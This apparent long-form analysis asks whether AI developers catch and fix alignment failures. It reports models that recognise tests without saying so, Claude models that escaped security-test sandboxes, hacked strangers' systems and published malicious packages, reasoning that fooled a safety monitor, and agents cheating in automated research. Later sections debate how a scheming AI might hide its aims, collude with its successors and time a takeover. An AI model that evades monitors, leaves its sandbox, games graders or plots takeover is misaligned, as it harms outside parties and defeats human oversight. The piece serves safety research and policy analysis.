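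That is encouraging about deliberate concealment, but it is weaker evidence about concealment produced by training, which doesn't require the model to control its reasoning. The model in Baker's experiment learned to cheat silently over thousands of rewarded attempts, with no instruction to hide anything. OpenAI makes the same distinction, noting that training pressure on the reasoning could make models harder to monitor even if they remain bad at controlling their reasoning.

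### Models that recognise a test

The 2026 results on evaluation awareness are more troubling, because models are saying less about something they appear to know. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, spent three working days on an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic published the findings:

| Model | Mentions that it may be in a test | Picks the test out of two conversations (chance = 50%) | Recognises a single conversation as a test |
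|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.4% | 62% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.0% | 72% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.3% | 80% | 45.5% |

The newest of the three models was the best at recognising tests and the least likely to mention them. A developer that searched transcripts for remarks about testing would have concluded that evaluation awareness had fallen by four-fifths. AISI found no sabotage of safety research, but warned that the model might behave differently if it saw a real opportunity.

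The recognition figures come from asking the model directly, so they show what it can work out when prompted, not that it was wondering about tests all along. By contrast, early versions of Opus 4.6 talked about being tested so much that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, decided it could learn little without substantial further experiments and declined to give a formal assessment. The difference may come from the scenarios the two groups used. Both groups ended up with weaker evidence about the model than they wanted.

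For Mythos Preview, Anthropic could examine the model's internal activity as well as its written reasoning. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural tests, the model suspected it was being tested but didn't write this down. The accidental exposure of its reasoning might have contributed to this, but nobody has shown that it did. Monitoring internal activity at least gives developers another way to notice errors, provided they don't train against that activity as well.

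An early version of Claude Opus 4.8 had a related habit, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). It often reasoned about what a grader would want, even in tasks that never mentioned one. When asked to schedule posts for a business, it worked out which details a grader would probably check. Anthropic found this worrying because it implied that the model prioritized appearing to succeed over succeeding. Many of these cases involved operating a computer through its screen, which was also one of the areas where graders had been able to see earlier models' reasoning.

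Anthropic saw no clear examples of this reasoning in the finished model, which also made fewer misleading claims about its work than its predecessors. In one test, it did not mention important failures in its own coding 3.7% of the time, compared with 27.6% for Mythos Preview. Its behaviour improved, but the disappearance of the reasoning is ambiguous, because the model may have stopped writing about graders while still thinking about them. Anthropic also reported preliminary evidence that the model was sometimes aware of graders without mentioning them.

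Redwood Research reports that Anthropic has nevertheless argued its assessment would probably have caught Mythos Preview if the model had been consistently pursuing its own aims. That may be true, since sustained scheming would have to get past several kinds of test at once. The assessment did less well at predicting reckless behaviour. Anthropic admits that when it first gave the model to employees, it did not know how much risk the model posed. It had seen some loosely similar cheating during training but could not tell how that would carry over to real use. The evaluation suite had not revealed the most concerning behaviour of the early pilot, which appeared in complicated internal work.

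This is the best evidence in Anthropic's record for releasing in steps, because limited use revealed what the tests had missed. The model's recklessness came to light because it did things that people could see, such as destroying files to get around an obstacle. The exposed reasoning had no visible effect, and employees could have used the model for months without discovering it. Even when people can see the behaviour, they can't take the model's reasoning at face value. Anthropic found that during a later incident, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet.

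## Are the errors understood and fixed?

The optimists' third premise requires a developer to work out the cause of an error and fix it. The incident in which Claude Mythos 5 called the real internet a simulation is a good test of this, because Anthropic published two explanations of it six weeks apart. It was one of four incidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. Anthropic disclosed three of them on July 30, 2026. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gave the second explanation on September 9 and added the fourth incident.

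### What the models did

All four incidents happened in exercises that ask a model to break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve hidden information. Irregular, an outside company, built the exercises. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but BTW Media reported that a misunderstanding between the two companies had left a path to the internet open. The models ran without the filters that stop customers from using Claude for attacks, which is normal in such tests. None of the instructions listed the systems that the models were allowed to attack.

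In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It recognised that the task had become impossible and tried to end the session, but a fault in Anthropic's test software kept the command from working. The model tried to give up seven more times. During this time it got into a stranger's machine, took administrator control of it and read one person's private information.

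In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was almost the same as the fictional company's. In the most aggressive run, it copied users' records and deleted an account. An unreleased research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target when the test environment shut down automatically after 24 hours. It searched for the target, broke into an unrelated system, and stopped when it recognised a real company's name.

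Mythos 5's actions were the most worrying. It published malicious software in the public repository that most programmers use to install Python packages, and 15 outside machines installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security firms that scan new packages. One of the 15 leaked a login, which the model used to enter a company's live database. The repository removed the package within an hour.

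Each of the seven runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a live monitor would have had plenty of time to stop it.

### Seven months to find the earliest incident

Anthropic found the January incident about seven months later, in August. In the meantime, it had released at least six models: Opus 4.6 itself, Mythos Preview (to selected organisations), Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Mythos 5 and Opus 5. The January model had reached the internet by the same route as a model in one of the later incidents, so staff might have prevented that later incident if they had noticed the first one in January and closed the route.

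Anthropic already had evidence of its oldest incident in its records. In July the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. It relied on an AI agent for the search because it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly, and the agent missed the set of transcripts containing that incident. Staff found the set in August because they were assembling records for METR, the organisation that had investigated OpenAI's agents after the break-in at Hugging Face.

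The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many, including training runs and many tests unrelated to security. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

That is reassuring, but four known cases are a small test of a search method. A method that catches only 75% of incidents would still find all four about 32% of the time, assuming it catches each independently.

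### How the diagnosis changed

In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures. Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it mistook them for part of the exercise, and the models' written reasoning mostly supported this. On that account, the staff and their partner had made an execution error by leaving the network open, and the models had acted on false information.

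In September Anthropic concluded that the models were also at fault. It identified biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify continuing, and recklessness, in which a model keeps pursuing its task even when this could do harm. It admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written.

Much of the evidence for the change came from resampling. Staff took the recording of an incident, cut it off at a chosen moment, and had the model continue from there many times. Then they changed one thing in the recording, such as a detail showing that a website was real, and repeated the process. If the model had done harm only because the set-up had misled it, better evidence should have made it stop.

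With Mythos 5, this didn't happen. When the model was about to commit to its plan, evidence that the network was real raised the share of continuations that acknowledged this possibility from about 11% to 88%. But the model still acted outside the exercise about as often as before. In one continuation, it wrote that the repository looked real, or like a very complete simulation, and that it was proceeding anyway.

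| Model | What staff changed in the recording | Continuations that still acted against outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Nothing | about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Evidence that the network was real | about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the system was on the public internet | 0% by the original route |
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
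| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23%, nearly all only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |
| Research model | Nothing | about 95% kept going for ten more steps |
| Research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the company was real | 0% |

The models went wrong in different ways. Opus 4.7 had already written in its reasoning that the website was real, so more evidence made no difference. It assumed it had permission because it could reach the site from the exercise. When staff asked whether it was authorised, it answered yes 75% of the time, but when they asked who had authorised it, it always answered that nobody had.

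The research model tested whether the internet was real, then drew the wrong conclusion. Its decision to stop looked like good judgment in July. In September's replays it stopped within ten steps only 5.5% of the time, so Anthropic may have been lucky. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten steps, it would have needed more than 120 steps to have an even chance of stopping. If it tended to repeat its earlier decisions, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

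Anthropic also showed the pieces of evidence from the incident one at a time to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly made that judgment at only 1% of its steps during the incident. It also admitted possible harm more often when told that nobody would see its answer (27% of the time, compared with 13%). Using tools that read a model's internal activity, Anthropic found some signs that the model had doubts it didn't write down, but these tools can produce false descriptions, and the company treats the result as weak evidence.

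Resampling has its own weaknesses. Staff start the replays partway through a run that was already going wrong, so a model may only be continuing what it has started. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when placed immediately before the model's next step, and in 40% when placed three steps earlier. AI graders also classified most of the results. Anthropic therefore trusts comparisons between versions of a recording more than any single percentage.

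The July explanation is still partly right. Mythos 5 mostly stopped when staff told it outright that the system was real, so its false belief did matter. The faulty set-up explains why the model began with that belief, but biased reasoning better explains why it kept the belief despite repeated signs that it was wrong.

### Why the label matters

If an incident is only an execution error, closing the network path and checking the partner's work is enough. If the model is also at fault, the developer has to change the training too, or the next leak will have the same result. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA blamed the pilots and overlooked the software. Anthropic at first blamed the set-up and overlooked the model.

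Suppose a fault opens one test in 1,000 to the internet, and a model that gets out attacks a stranger half the time. That would produce an average of five attacks in 10,000 tests. A tenfold improvement in either the sealing of the tests or the model's behaviour would reduce this to 0.5, and both together would reduce it to 0.05. A company that files the attacks as execution errors gets only one of these improvements.

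A test by the UK's AI Security Institute supports the September diagnosis. Mythos 5 had internet access because the institute had deliberately left it on, not because of a misconfiguration. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model still took actions beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, and that these actions affected real people and organisations.

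But execution errors still played a large part. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the tests had been sealed as intended. The early Opus 4.6 tried to quit and couldn't. When staff replayed the research model's run with a working way to quit, it quit every time within four steps of discovering that its target was gone. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* emphasizes the partner that built all four tests and describes the incidents as a problem in the supply chain for evaluations. Fixing that supply chain would have prevented these four incidents but would not have helped at the UK institute, which ran its own test with internet access enabled.

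### The search for a cause in training

Anthropic also investigated why Mythos 5 reasoned this way, and found a few clues but no single root cause. In about one training episode in 4,000, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that it was in a simulation. Most of these episodes involved operating a computer through its screen, in tasks where a flaw had made the intended solution unavailable. The model guessed passwords, made up data or reset other people's accounts.

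In those tasks the model was in a simulation. Training in many simulated worlds may incline a model to conclude that it's in one whenever it is unsure. Yet the behaviour became rarer as training went on, so the training doesn't seem to have consistently rewarded it. Anthropic suspects that some models break out of their sandboxes mainly because of a broader habit of exploiting flawed tasks for reward. In a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, eight ordinary Claude models never attacked, but a version of Opus 4.8 that staff had deliberately trained to exploit its tasks carried out the attack in 38% of runs.

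The company found one mistake of its own. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first practised on tasks that legitimate obstacles made impossible, and earned a reward only for accepting failure. The second skipped these exercises and also lost points for asking unnecessary questions. Staff suspected that the exercises made the model lazy, and employees found the second version much more usable. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the variation staff had seen between training runs, so they released it.

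Anthropic now calls removing the exercises a mistake. In a later experiment, staff continued training a partly trained Mythos 5 with a wider set of the exercises. Its average score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 10 where 1 is best, improved from 5.2 to 2.8. The released model, trained from the same starting point, scored 4.1.

Leaving out a safety method that works is close to an execution error, but this omission was harder to recognise than a mistyped folder name. Staff had little evidence at the time that the exercises would help. They had a measurement that suggested a benefit, but they dismissed it as noise.

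### What the fixes achieved

Anthropic has since sealed its test environments more tightly, set requirements for partners, and added monitors that halt a run when a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet. It also built simulations of the incidents to see how other models would behave, including a security exercise that a model can solve only by going outside the permitted scope and ordinary technical work that it can't finish without leaving its sandbox.

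| Model | Took a severely harmful action in the security exercise | Tried to leave its sandbox during other work |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The two newest models in the table are much better than Mythos 5, but in the security exercise they are no better than Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and may be slightly worse. That column mostly shows that Mythos 5 was unusually bad and that its successors returned to roughly the earlier level. The sandbox column is better evidence of progress, since the rate fell from 56% to zero, with Mythos 5 as the exception.

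Anthropic warns against reading much into the exact figures or the order of the models. An automated tester tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. The newer models also took severe actions only after correctly stating that the environment was fake.

The four incidents also contributed little to the improvement. Anthropic had finished Opus 5 before it disclosed any of them, and it had not tracked biased reasoning closely until it investigated. It attributes the improvement to separate changes, such as removing flawed tasks and adding alignment training. This reflects well on Anthropic's general methods, but it is weaker evidence that developers learn from incidents, because Anthropic had not yet identified the fault when it made these changes.

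Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch this behaviour, though it designed them to catch sandbox escapes and tested them on incidents it already knew about. Another new monitor checks transcripts afterwards for sabotage and extreme recklessness. Staff tested it on three incidents, and it would have caught two but missed the one involving Mythos 5.

That monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning convinced the monitor that the environment was a simulation and nobody was at risk. When staff removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about 50%. Reasoning had helped the monitor that Baker and colleagues tested, because their model wrote down that it was cheating. Reasoning misleads a monitor when the model has wrongly concluded that no harm is possible. Running the monitor with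 and without the reasoning and using the more worrying result would be an inexpensive precaution, though it would produce more false alarms.

In November Anthropic published a further test, called Siren. A model does routine maintenance work in a sandbox that has a deliberate weakness, with something useful, such as a login, left outside it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 misused what it found in 25.8% of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%. The newest models did so in 0.6% to 1.6%, although they looked or tried to look outside the sandbox in 21% to 32%.

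Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* reports that the newest models wrote that they might be in a test in 43% to 67% of scenarios, compared with 29% and 36% for the two older ones. The researchers can't tell whether suspicion or training made the newest models careful. A rough calculation suggests that voiced suspicion can't fully explain their lower rates of misbehavior. If a model misbehaved in 1.6% of scenarios, voiced suspicion in 67%, and misbehaved only when it had voiced none, its rate in the remaining 33% would be just under 5%, still well below the 12.7% for Mythos 5.1. Suspicion that the models didn't write down could explain more.

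Clubic also reports that models left the sandbox 68% to 96% less often when researchers described it to them and gave them six rules, including one to stop and tell someone when a task needs access they don't have. With these instructions, the newest models left the sandbox in about 2% of scenarios or fewer, but Mythos 5 still did in nearly a quarter. The models in the original incidents had no such rules.

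### What outside investigators have found

Anthropic's account of these causes comes mostly from its own investigation of its own products. It did publish the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident so that others could check its analysis. It also signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents over eight weeks, with the option to extend. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who are free to share confidential information.

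METR does not appear to have published its findings on the four incidents by the end of November 2026. It has written several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. One of them, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), draws only on Anthropic's own August report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions.

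METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on much fuller access and examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. Readers therefore have to take METR's word for much of the evidence. That is still better than taking Anthropic's word, but an NTSB report lets outsiders follow the evidence from the wreckage to the probable cause.

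Access has improved since the company signed the agreement. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was starting to get access similar to that of employees, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. The September diagnosis will be much more credible if METR confirms it. If METR disagrees, Anthropic may be fixing the wrong problem.

### Whether fixing will get faster

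Once a developer knows what is wrong, AI may greatly speed up the repair. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents tried to train ten faults out of small open models (about 2 to 7 billion parameters). The faults included deception, sycophancy, inventing facts, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

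For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent studied earlier research, chose a training method and wrote a short paper describing it. Another AI system checked the code for cheating. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and a separate program scored the result on three to five tests. The agents shared their scores and tried again. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers hid another test from them completely.

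For each test, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result a method closed. The score is the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method that closes 90% of the gap on one test and 10% on another scores 30%, where an ordinary average would give 50%. A method scores zero if it makes no improvement on even one test. The researchers also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

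The best methods closed 96% of the gap for exploiting flawed goals, 82% for deception and 79% for obeying instructions hidden in data. They averaged about 59% over the ten faults. The agents did worst on sycophancy, the fault in OpenAI's GPT-4o update, closing 26% of the gap. The best-ranked methods also beat the original model on the hidden test for all ten faults, and the gains held in models up to 4.7 times as large.

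For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. The agents overtook the best human ideas after about six hours on average. An agent costs roughly $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, plus the computing for training. The study paid its researchers $150 an hour, so an idea that took the full eight hours cost $1,200.

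The contest favoured the agents, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas. Chen and colleagues regard the contest mainly as evidence for dividing the work, with people building the tests and agents searching for methods. The agents cheated in 2.4% of the 1,601 runs that the researchers monitored. Some resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score, some built training data to imitate a test, and some hid a step that broke the rules. The researchers excluded these runs, but any cheating they didn't detect would remain in the results.

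They also tried the approach on a much larger model. With Claude Sonnet 5 as the researcher, an early version of Opus 4.8 came close to the alignment scores of the released model after training on only about 2,400 examples. The comparison covers just the ten faults in the study, so it doesn't show that the two versions were equally safe overall.

The study's main limit is that every fault already had public tests. An agent can improve a score only after someone has decided what to measure, and nobody had done so in Anthropic's four incidents. The company had no test for biased reasoning until it investigated. The January incident was diagnosed in September after going unnoticed for about seven months, and faster repairs would not have shortened that delay.

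AI is also speeding up the work that creates new errors. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. At that rate, if an error goes unnoticed for seven months, models improve as much in that time as they used to in about 13 months.

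## Do lessons carry over to much more capable systems?

Faster repairs help only if they keep working as models improve. The optimists' fourth premise is that a fix for one model also works on the next. Most pessimists don't dispute that this often happens between successive releases, but they doubt it will happen with the first model strong enough to overpower the people who could correct it.

### Before and after

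In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) divide AI development into two periods. In the first, no AI is powerful enough to kill everyone or to stop its makers from changing its goals. In the second, an AI would succeed if it tried, so it must never try. They argue that developers test their methods in the first period, when they can survive a bad result, but need those methods to work in the second.

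An online supplement to the book illustrates the difference with a co-worker named Bob. Suppose you are thinking of making Bob dictator of your country, and you first let him play dictator of your town to see whether he abuses the position. He behaves well, but you have learned little, because the townspeople were watching and could still beat him up and refuse him the job. He also never had the option of ordering the army to intimidate parliament.

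If a model has a goal its makers would forbid, that goal gives it a reason to behave well only while they can correct it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that developers could test a model by staging a fake opportunity to escape correction. But they argue that to know whether the model would treat a real opportunity the same way, developers would need a well-tested theory of how such minds work and how they change as they grow more capable. Nobody has such a theory. Staging is also getting harder, since the newest model in AISI's comparison was the best at recognising tests.

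Gradual progress doesn't remove the gap. Replying to a critic, Yudkowsky wrote that people can observe and learn from their failures before the gap, but that failures after it kill the people observing them. However slowly developers cross the gap, their methods still have to work on the other side.

*Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to a critical review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares aligning a much more capable AI to deflecting an asteroid that astronomers have only just noticed heading for Earth. Much of what engineers know about flying spacecraft would be relevant, but they would get only one attempt. On this view, earlier alignment work is useful but probably not enough. Developers would learn something from an AI that tried to take over and failed, but they would still have no experience of an AI that could succeed.

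In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, Yudkowsky wrote about problems that people are "not on course to solve in practice in time on the first critical try". His critics sometimes miss that he did not claim these problems are impossible in principle. Scientists usually get unlimited time and retries, but he thinks alignment researchers won't.

Each later, more capable system brings another critical try, so the phrase "first critical try" can mislead. If ten such systems each have a 5% chance of causing an unrecoverable disaster, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. If what developers learn from each success halves the next system's risk, the total falls to about 10%. Learning therefore still matters after the first critical try, but developers must learn without ever observing the failure they most need to understand.

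### What Christiano accepts and what he denies

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano agrees with about half of Yudkowsky's list. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he accepts that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but rejects the claim that they can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. He accuses Yudkowsky of switching between the two claims. He argues that researchers can already build small-scale examples of alignment failures and test remedies on them, and that they know of goals they haven't met, such as standards for understanding what happens inside a model.

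Christiano also doubts that developers will ever need to make the one big leap Yudkowsky pictures, in which someone develops a method on weak systems and then has to apply it to very strong ones. Companies keep training as their models gradually become more intelligent, so a method has to keep working through many small changes, and staff can adjust it along the way.

The hardest case for this view is a model that behaves well to deceive its developers. Christiano thinks researchers can study this problem in advance too. He argues that if they don't solve it, they won't see the other problems and will probably die from this one. He therefore sees deception as one serious problem to solve early, after which researchers can study the others.

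He also argues that an AI couldn't easily hide its abilities. Training constantly rewards models for impressive work, so it selects against any model that holds back. Before an AI could do something overwhelming, people would have seen earlier ones do slightly less impressive things. This is a good argument about abilities but a weaker one about aims, because a model that writes excellent code while waiting for a chance to seize power gets the same reward as one that only wants to write excellent code.

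Christiano thinks companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so events won't force them to solve it until too late. Aviation had a stronger incentive to fix its safety problems, because airlines can't sell many tickets on aircraft that keep crashing. Christiano also sees a good chance that a catastrophe would look like an abrupt coup, and he expects no clear alarm beforehand. He thinks this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but not much harder scientifically.

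### Barak's growing failures

Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, rejects the division into before and after. In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), he wrote that AI abilities have grown exponentially but continuously, and that different skills pass the human level at different times. He expects a series of failures, each worse than the last, well before any AI could kill everyone. If humanity fails, he thinks it will have missed many chances. He acknowledges that people may explain the failures away.

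In Barak's rewritten story of Bob, companies build many generations of Bobs and give them real jobs, first as interns, then as senior staff who manage other Bobs, and perhaps eventually as mayors and governors. For these trials to mislead everyone, each Bob would have to hide his intentions perfectly while still making mistakes in everything else he does.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied with a case in which that could happen. Suppose models that secretly plan against their makers can reliably avoid detection above a capability level X, but can take over only at a much higher level Y. Suppose also that these models cooperate, so each is willing to leave the takeover to a later one. Developers can then study only the schemers below X and must hope that what they learn still works up to Y. Between the two levels, a method that stops scheming would look the same as one that only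 makes a model hide it better.

Barak finds the alliance implausible because a model would have to care only about taking over the world, identify with its successors and wait for them, and pass up every smaller opportunity to pursue its own goals. He expects unwanted tendencies to grow or shrink gradually from model to model, and to be visible. Greenblatt broadly agrees that researchers will probably be able to study scheming in advance, but he worries that schemers will try to avoid being studied, that there may be few capable ones to examine, and that researchers may have very little time.

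They disagreed more about the warning signs than about the aftermath. Barak accepts that AI models could eventually cause damage as severe as human extinction if they all turned malicious at once after people had come to rely on them.

Another point of dispute was whether a safety method can fail suddenly. In the book's scenario, a model becomes dangerous during a 16-hour run on 200,000 processors. Barak doesn't believe an alignment technique would work one day and fail completely after such a run. A commenter replied that training often looks good under light pressure and goes wrong under heavier pressure. Barak answered that developers would be able to see the deterioration.

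The experiment by Baker and colleagues is evidence against Barak on this point. The model shifted gradually to silent cheating, as he would expect, but the monitor raised fewer alarms as the method failed.

Barak also called the before-and-after view anti-empirical, because its supporters can dismiss any good result as coming from the wrong period. He asked what evidence from current AI would change their expectations. One commenter said that near-zero failure on safety tasks that models are already capable of doing would, as would a full human understanding of the smallest version of GPT-2. Neither has happened. The view isn't immune to evidence, since the commenter could name some that would matter, but they said that even the first would probably not change their overall conclusion.

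### Would bad tendencies show in time?

Barak disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares mainly about whether a model's unwanted tendencies would show before it could act on them successfully. He thinks they would, because models are imperfect and there are many of them. Yudkowsky and Soares think dangerous models would have good reason to wait until they could succeed.

A commenter on Barak's post described how gradual progress could lead to a sudden takeover attempt if a model waits for good enough odds. In the example, a model's chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and the model will try only when it believes the chance has reached 23%. It does nothing for 22 days, then makes an all-out attempt. A careful company might trick the model into overestimating its chances by five points. The model would then try on day 18, with an 18% chance of succeeding. If the company survived,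 it could study the model.

This trick is less useful against a more patient model. If the model would otherwise wait for a 95% chance of success, the same deception would only get it to act at 90%. The resulting warning does little harm if the model is reckless, but is nearly as bad as the disaster if the model is patient.

Barak's best reply is that all the copies of a model would have to be patient. If each of 100 copies has a 2% chance of giving itself away and they act independently, the chance that at least one does is about 87%. But copies of one model aren't independent, and if they all reason the same way, the chance may be close to 2%. The agents that broke into Hugging Face fell between these two cases, since about 700 joined the attack and others refused.

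Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* scenario, a forecast of how AI might escape human control, described the evidence that would move him towards Barak's view. He expects progress to be continuous but fast, so he doesn't expect an AI to scheme against its own company, take over its data centre or win its leaders' trust, and then get caught, before another AI succeeds. If several AIs were caught first, he would think people had several chances to learn how to control such systems.

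The Hugging Face break-in partly fits his description, since the agents took control of one of OpenAI's internal services, attacked its research systems, and were shut down. But they were trying to pass a test, and no published evidence suggests that they had a long-term plan to deceive OpenAI.

The incidents of 2026 therefore support Barak's view of reckless models, which showed their tendencies early and did increasing harm. They provide little evidence about patient ones. One of Barak's co-authors on a paper about scheming disagreed with him about what failure would look like. The co-author expects the observed rate of misbehaviour to fall to zero as models become more aware of their situation and companies train them harder on safety, and expects this to look like progress. If so, Barak's expectation of growing failures would be wrong in the case that matters most, and nobody would know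 it from the record.

### Which lessons from execution errors carry over

Yudkowsky and Soares mostly argue that nobody has a method that would work on a superintelligence. Calling a mistake an execution error assumes that somebody does, so their argument applies differently to such mistakes. Some lessons from execution errors are about how staff work, and others are about how a model behaves.

Some lessons are procedural, such as checking what a grader can read. Staff alter the reasoning in a stored episode, rerun the grader, and see whether the score changes. The result depends on the training software, not on whether the model in training is weak or strong, honest or deceptive, so the move to much more capable systems barely affects the check. Training a model to accept failure is a behavioural lesson. It worked in Anthropic's experiment on Mythos 5, but whether it would work on a much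 stronger model depends on what that model does when it has options that Mythos 5 never had.

| Lesson from 2025–26 | What has to stay true for it to carry over |
|---|---|
| Check whether graders can read the reasoning | Training still uses graders and written reasoning, and someone reliable runs the check |
| Scan all records, including old ones, for incidents | Incidents still leave records that the scan can recognise |
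| Close the known routes out of a sandbox | The next model finds no route that staff overlooked |
| Give a model a working way to quit | The next model still prefers to quit when its task is impossible |
| Train a model on impossible tasks so that it accepts failure | The next model behaves the same way when the opportunity is real |

The table runs from lessons that depend mostly on people and software, near the top, to lessons that depend mostly on the model, near the bottom, with containment in between. A sandbox that contained one model may fail with the next simply because the next one keeps trying, as OpenAI found with its long-running model.

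Developers can also measure how well they catch their own mistakes without trusting the model. A company could deliberately misconfigure one grader in every thousand and count how many its staff catch. That measurement would mean the same thing before and after the jump to much more capable systems, but no one can be sure that a model's score on an honesty test would.

A rate of mistakes that is tolerable while developers can recover from them may be intolerable once they can't. Suppose a safety method involves 200 steps and staff carry out each correctly 99.9% of the time. The chance of completing a run without a mistake is about 82%. Mistakes are a nuisance when developers can repeat the run, but when a failure can't be undone, there could be an 18% chance of disaster even with a perfect method, unless the method tolerates some mistakes. Developers can reduce this risk in advance by designing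 methods with overlapping safeguards and practising them on weaker models.

The procedural lessons also depend more on the models as AI systems take over the work. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. If a model writes the grader, runs the check and reports the result, the check is only as reliable as that model is honest. Keeping a few checks simple enough for a person to run would preserve some independence from the models.

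### Is progress smooth?

Barak's argument assumes that each model differs only modestly from the last. The data support him on average and contradict him in places.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines scores on many benchmarks into one Capabilities Index. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the pace increased by about 90% in April 2024, to roughly 15 points a year. A later Epoch estimate is 14 points a year since September 2024, and the rate from GPT-5 to Astra was about 16, so recent progress on this measure has been fast and steady.

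ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve completely, gives a very different impression. The best model scored 0.5% when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on July 24, and the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a score of 62.7% for Astra on September 3, measured with the same standard software used for every developer. A developer who judged models' abilities from this test in March would have been badly wrong by September.

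Some of the abruptness comes from the scale. A test score moves slowly near zero and near 100% and quickly in between. Converting scores to odds, the ratio of success to failure, removes much of this effect. If each score is treated as a success rate, the odds were about 1 to 199 in March, 0.43 to 1 in July and 1.7 to 1 in September, roughly tripling each month over both intervals. Extending the trend from March to July would have predicted about 66% for September 3, close to the actual result. Three points from two developers can't establish a law, and ARC's scoring isn't a simple success rate, but the results show that steady improvement can look like a jump.

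This helps both sides. Barak can argue that a developer who measures progress on the right scale can see a change coming, though nobody has a reliable scale for the chance of a successful takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares can argue that what matters is when a model goes from failing to succeeding at something dangerous, which can happen quickly even when progress is smooth.

Developers can also produce a jump in capability without building a new model. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with software that used context-management features designed by OpenAI. A safety lesson from a model running in one set of software may therefore not hold for the same model in another.

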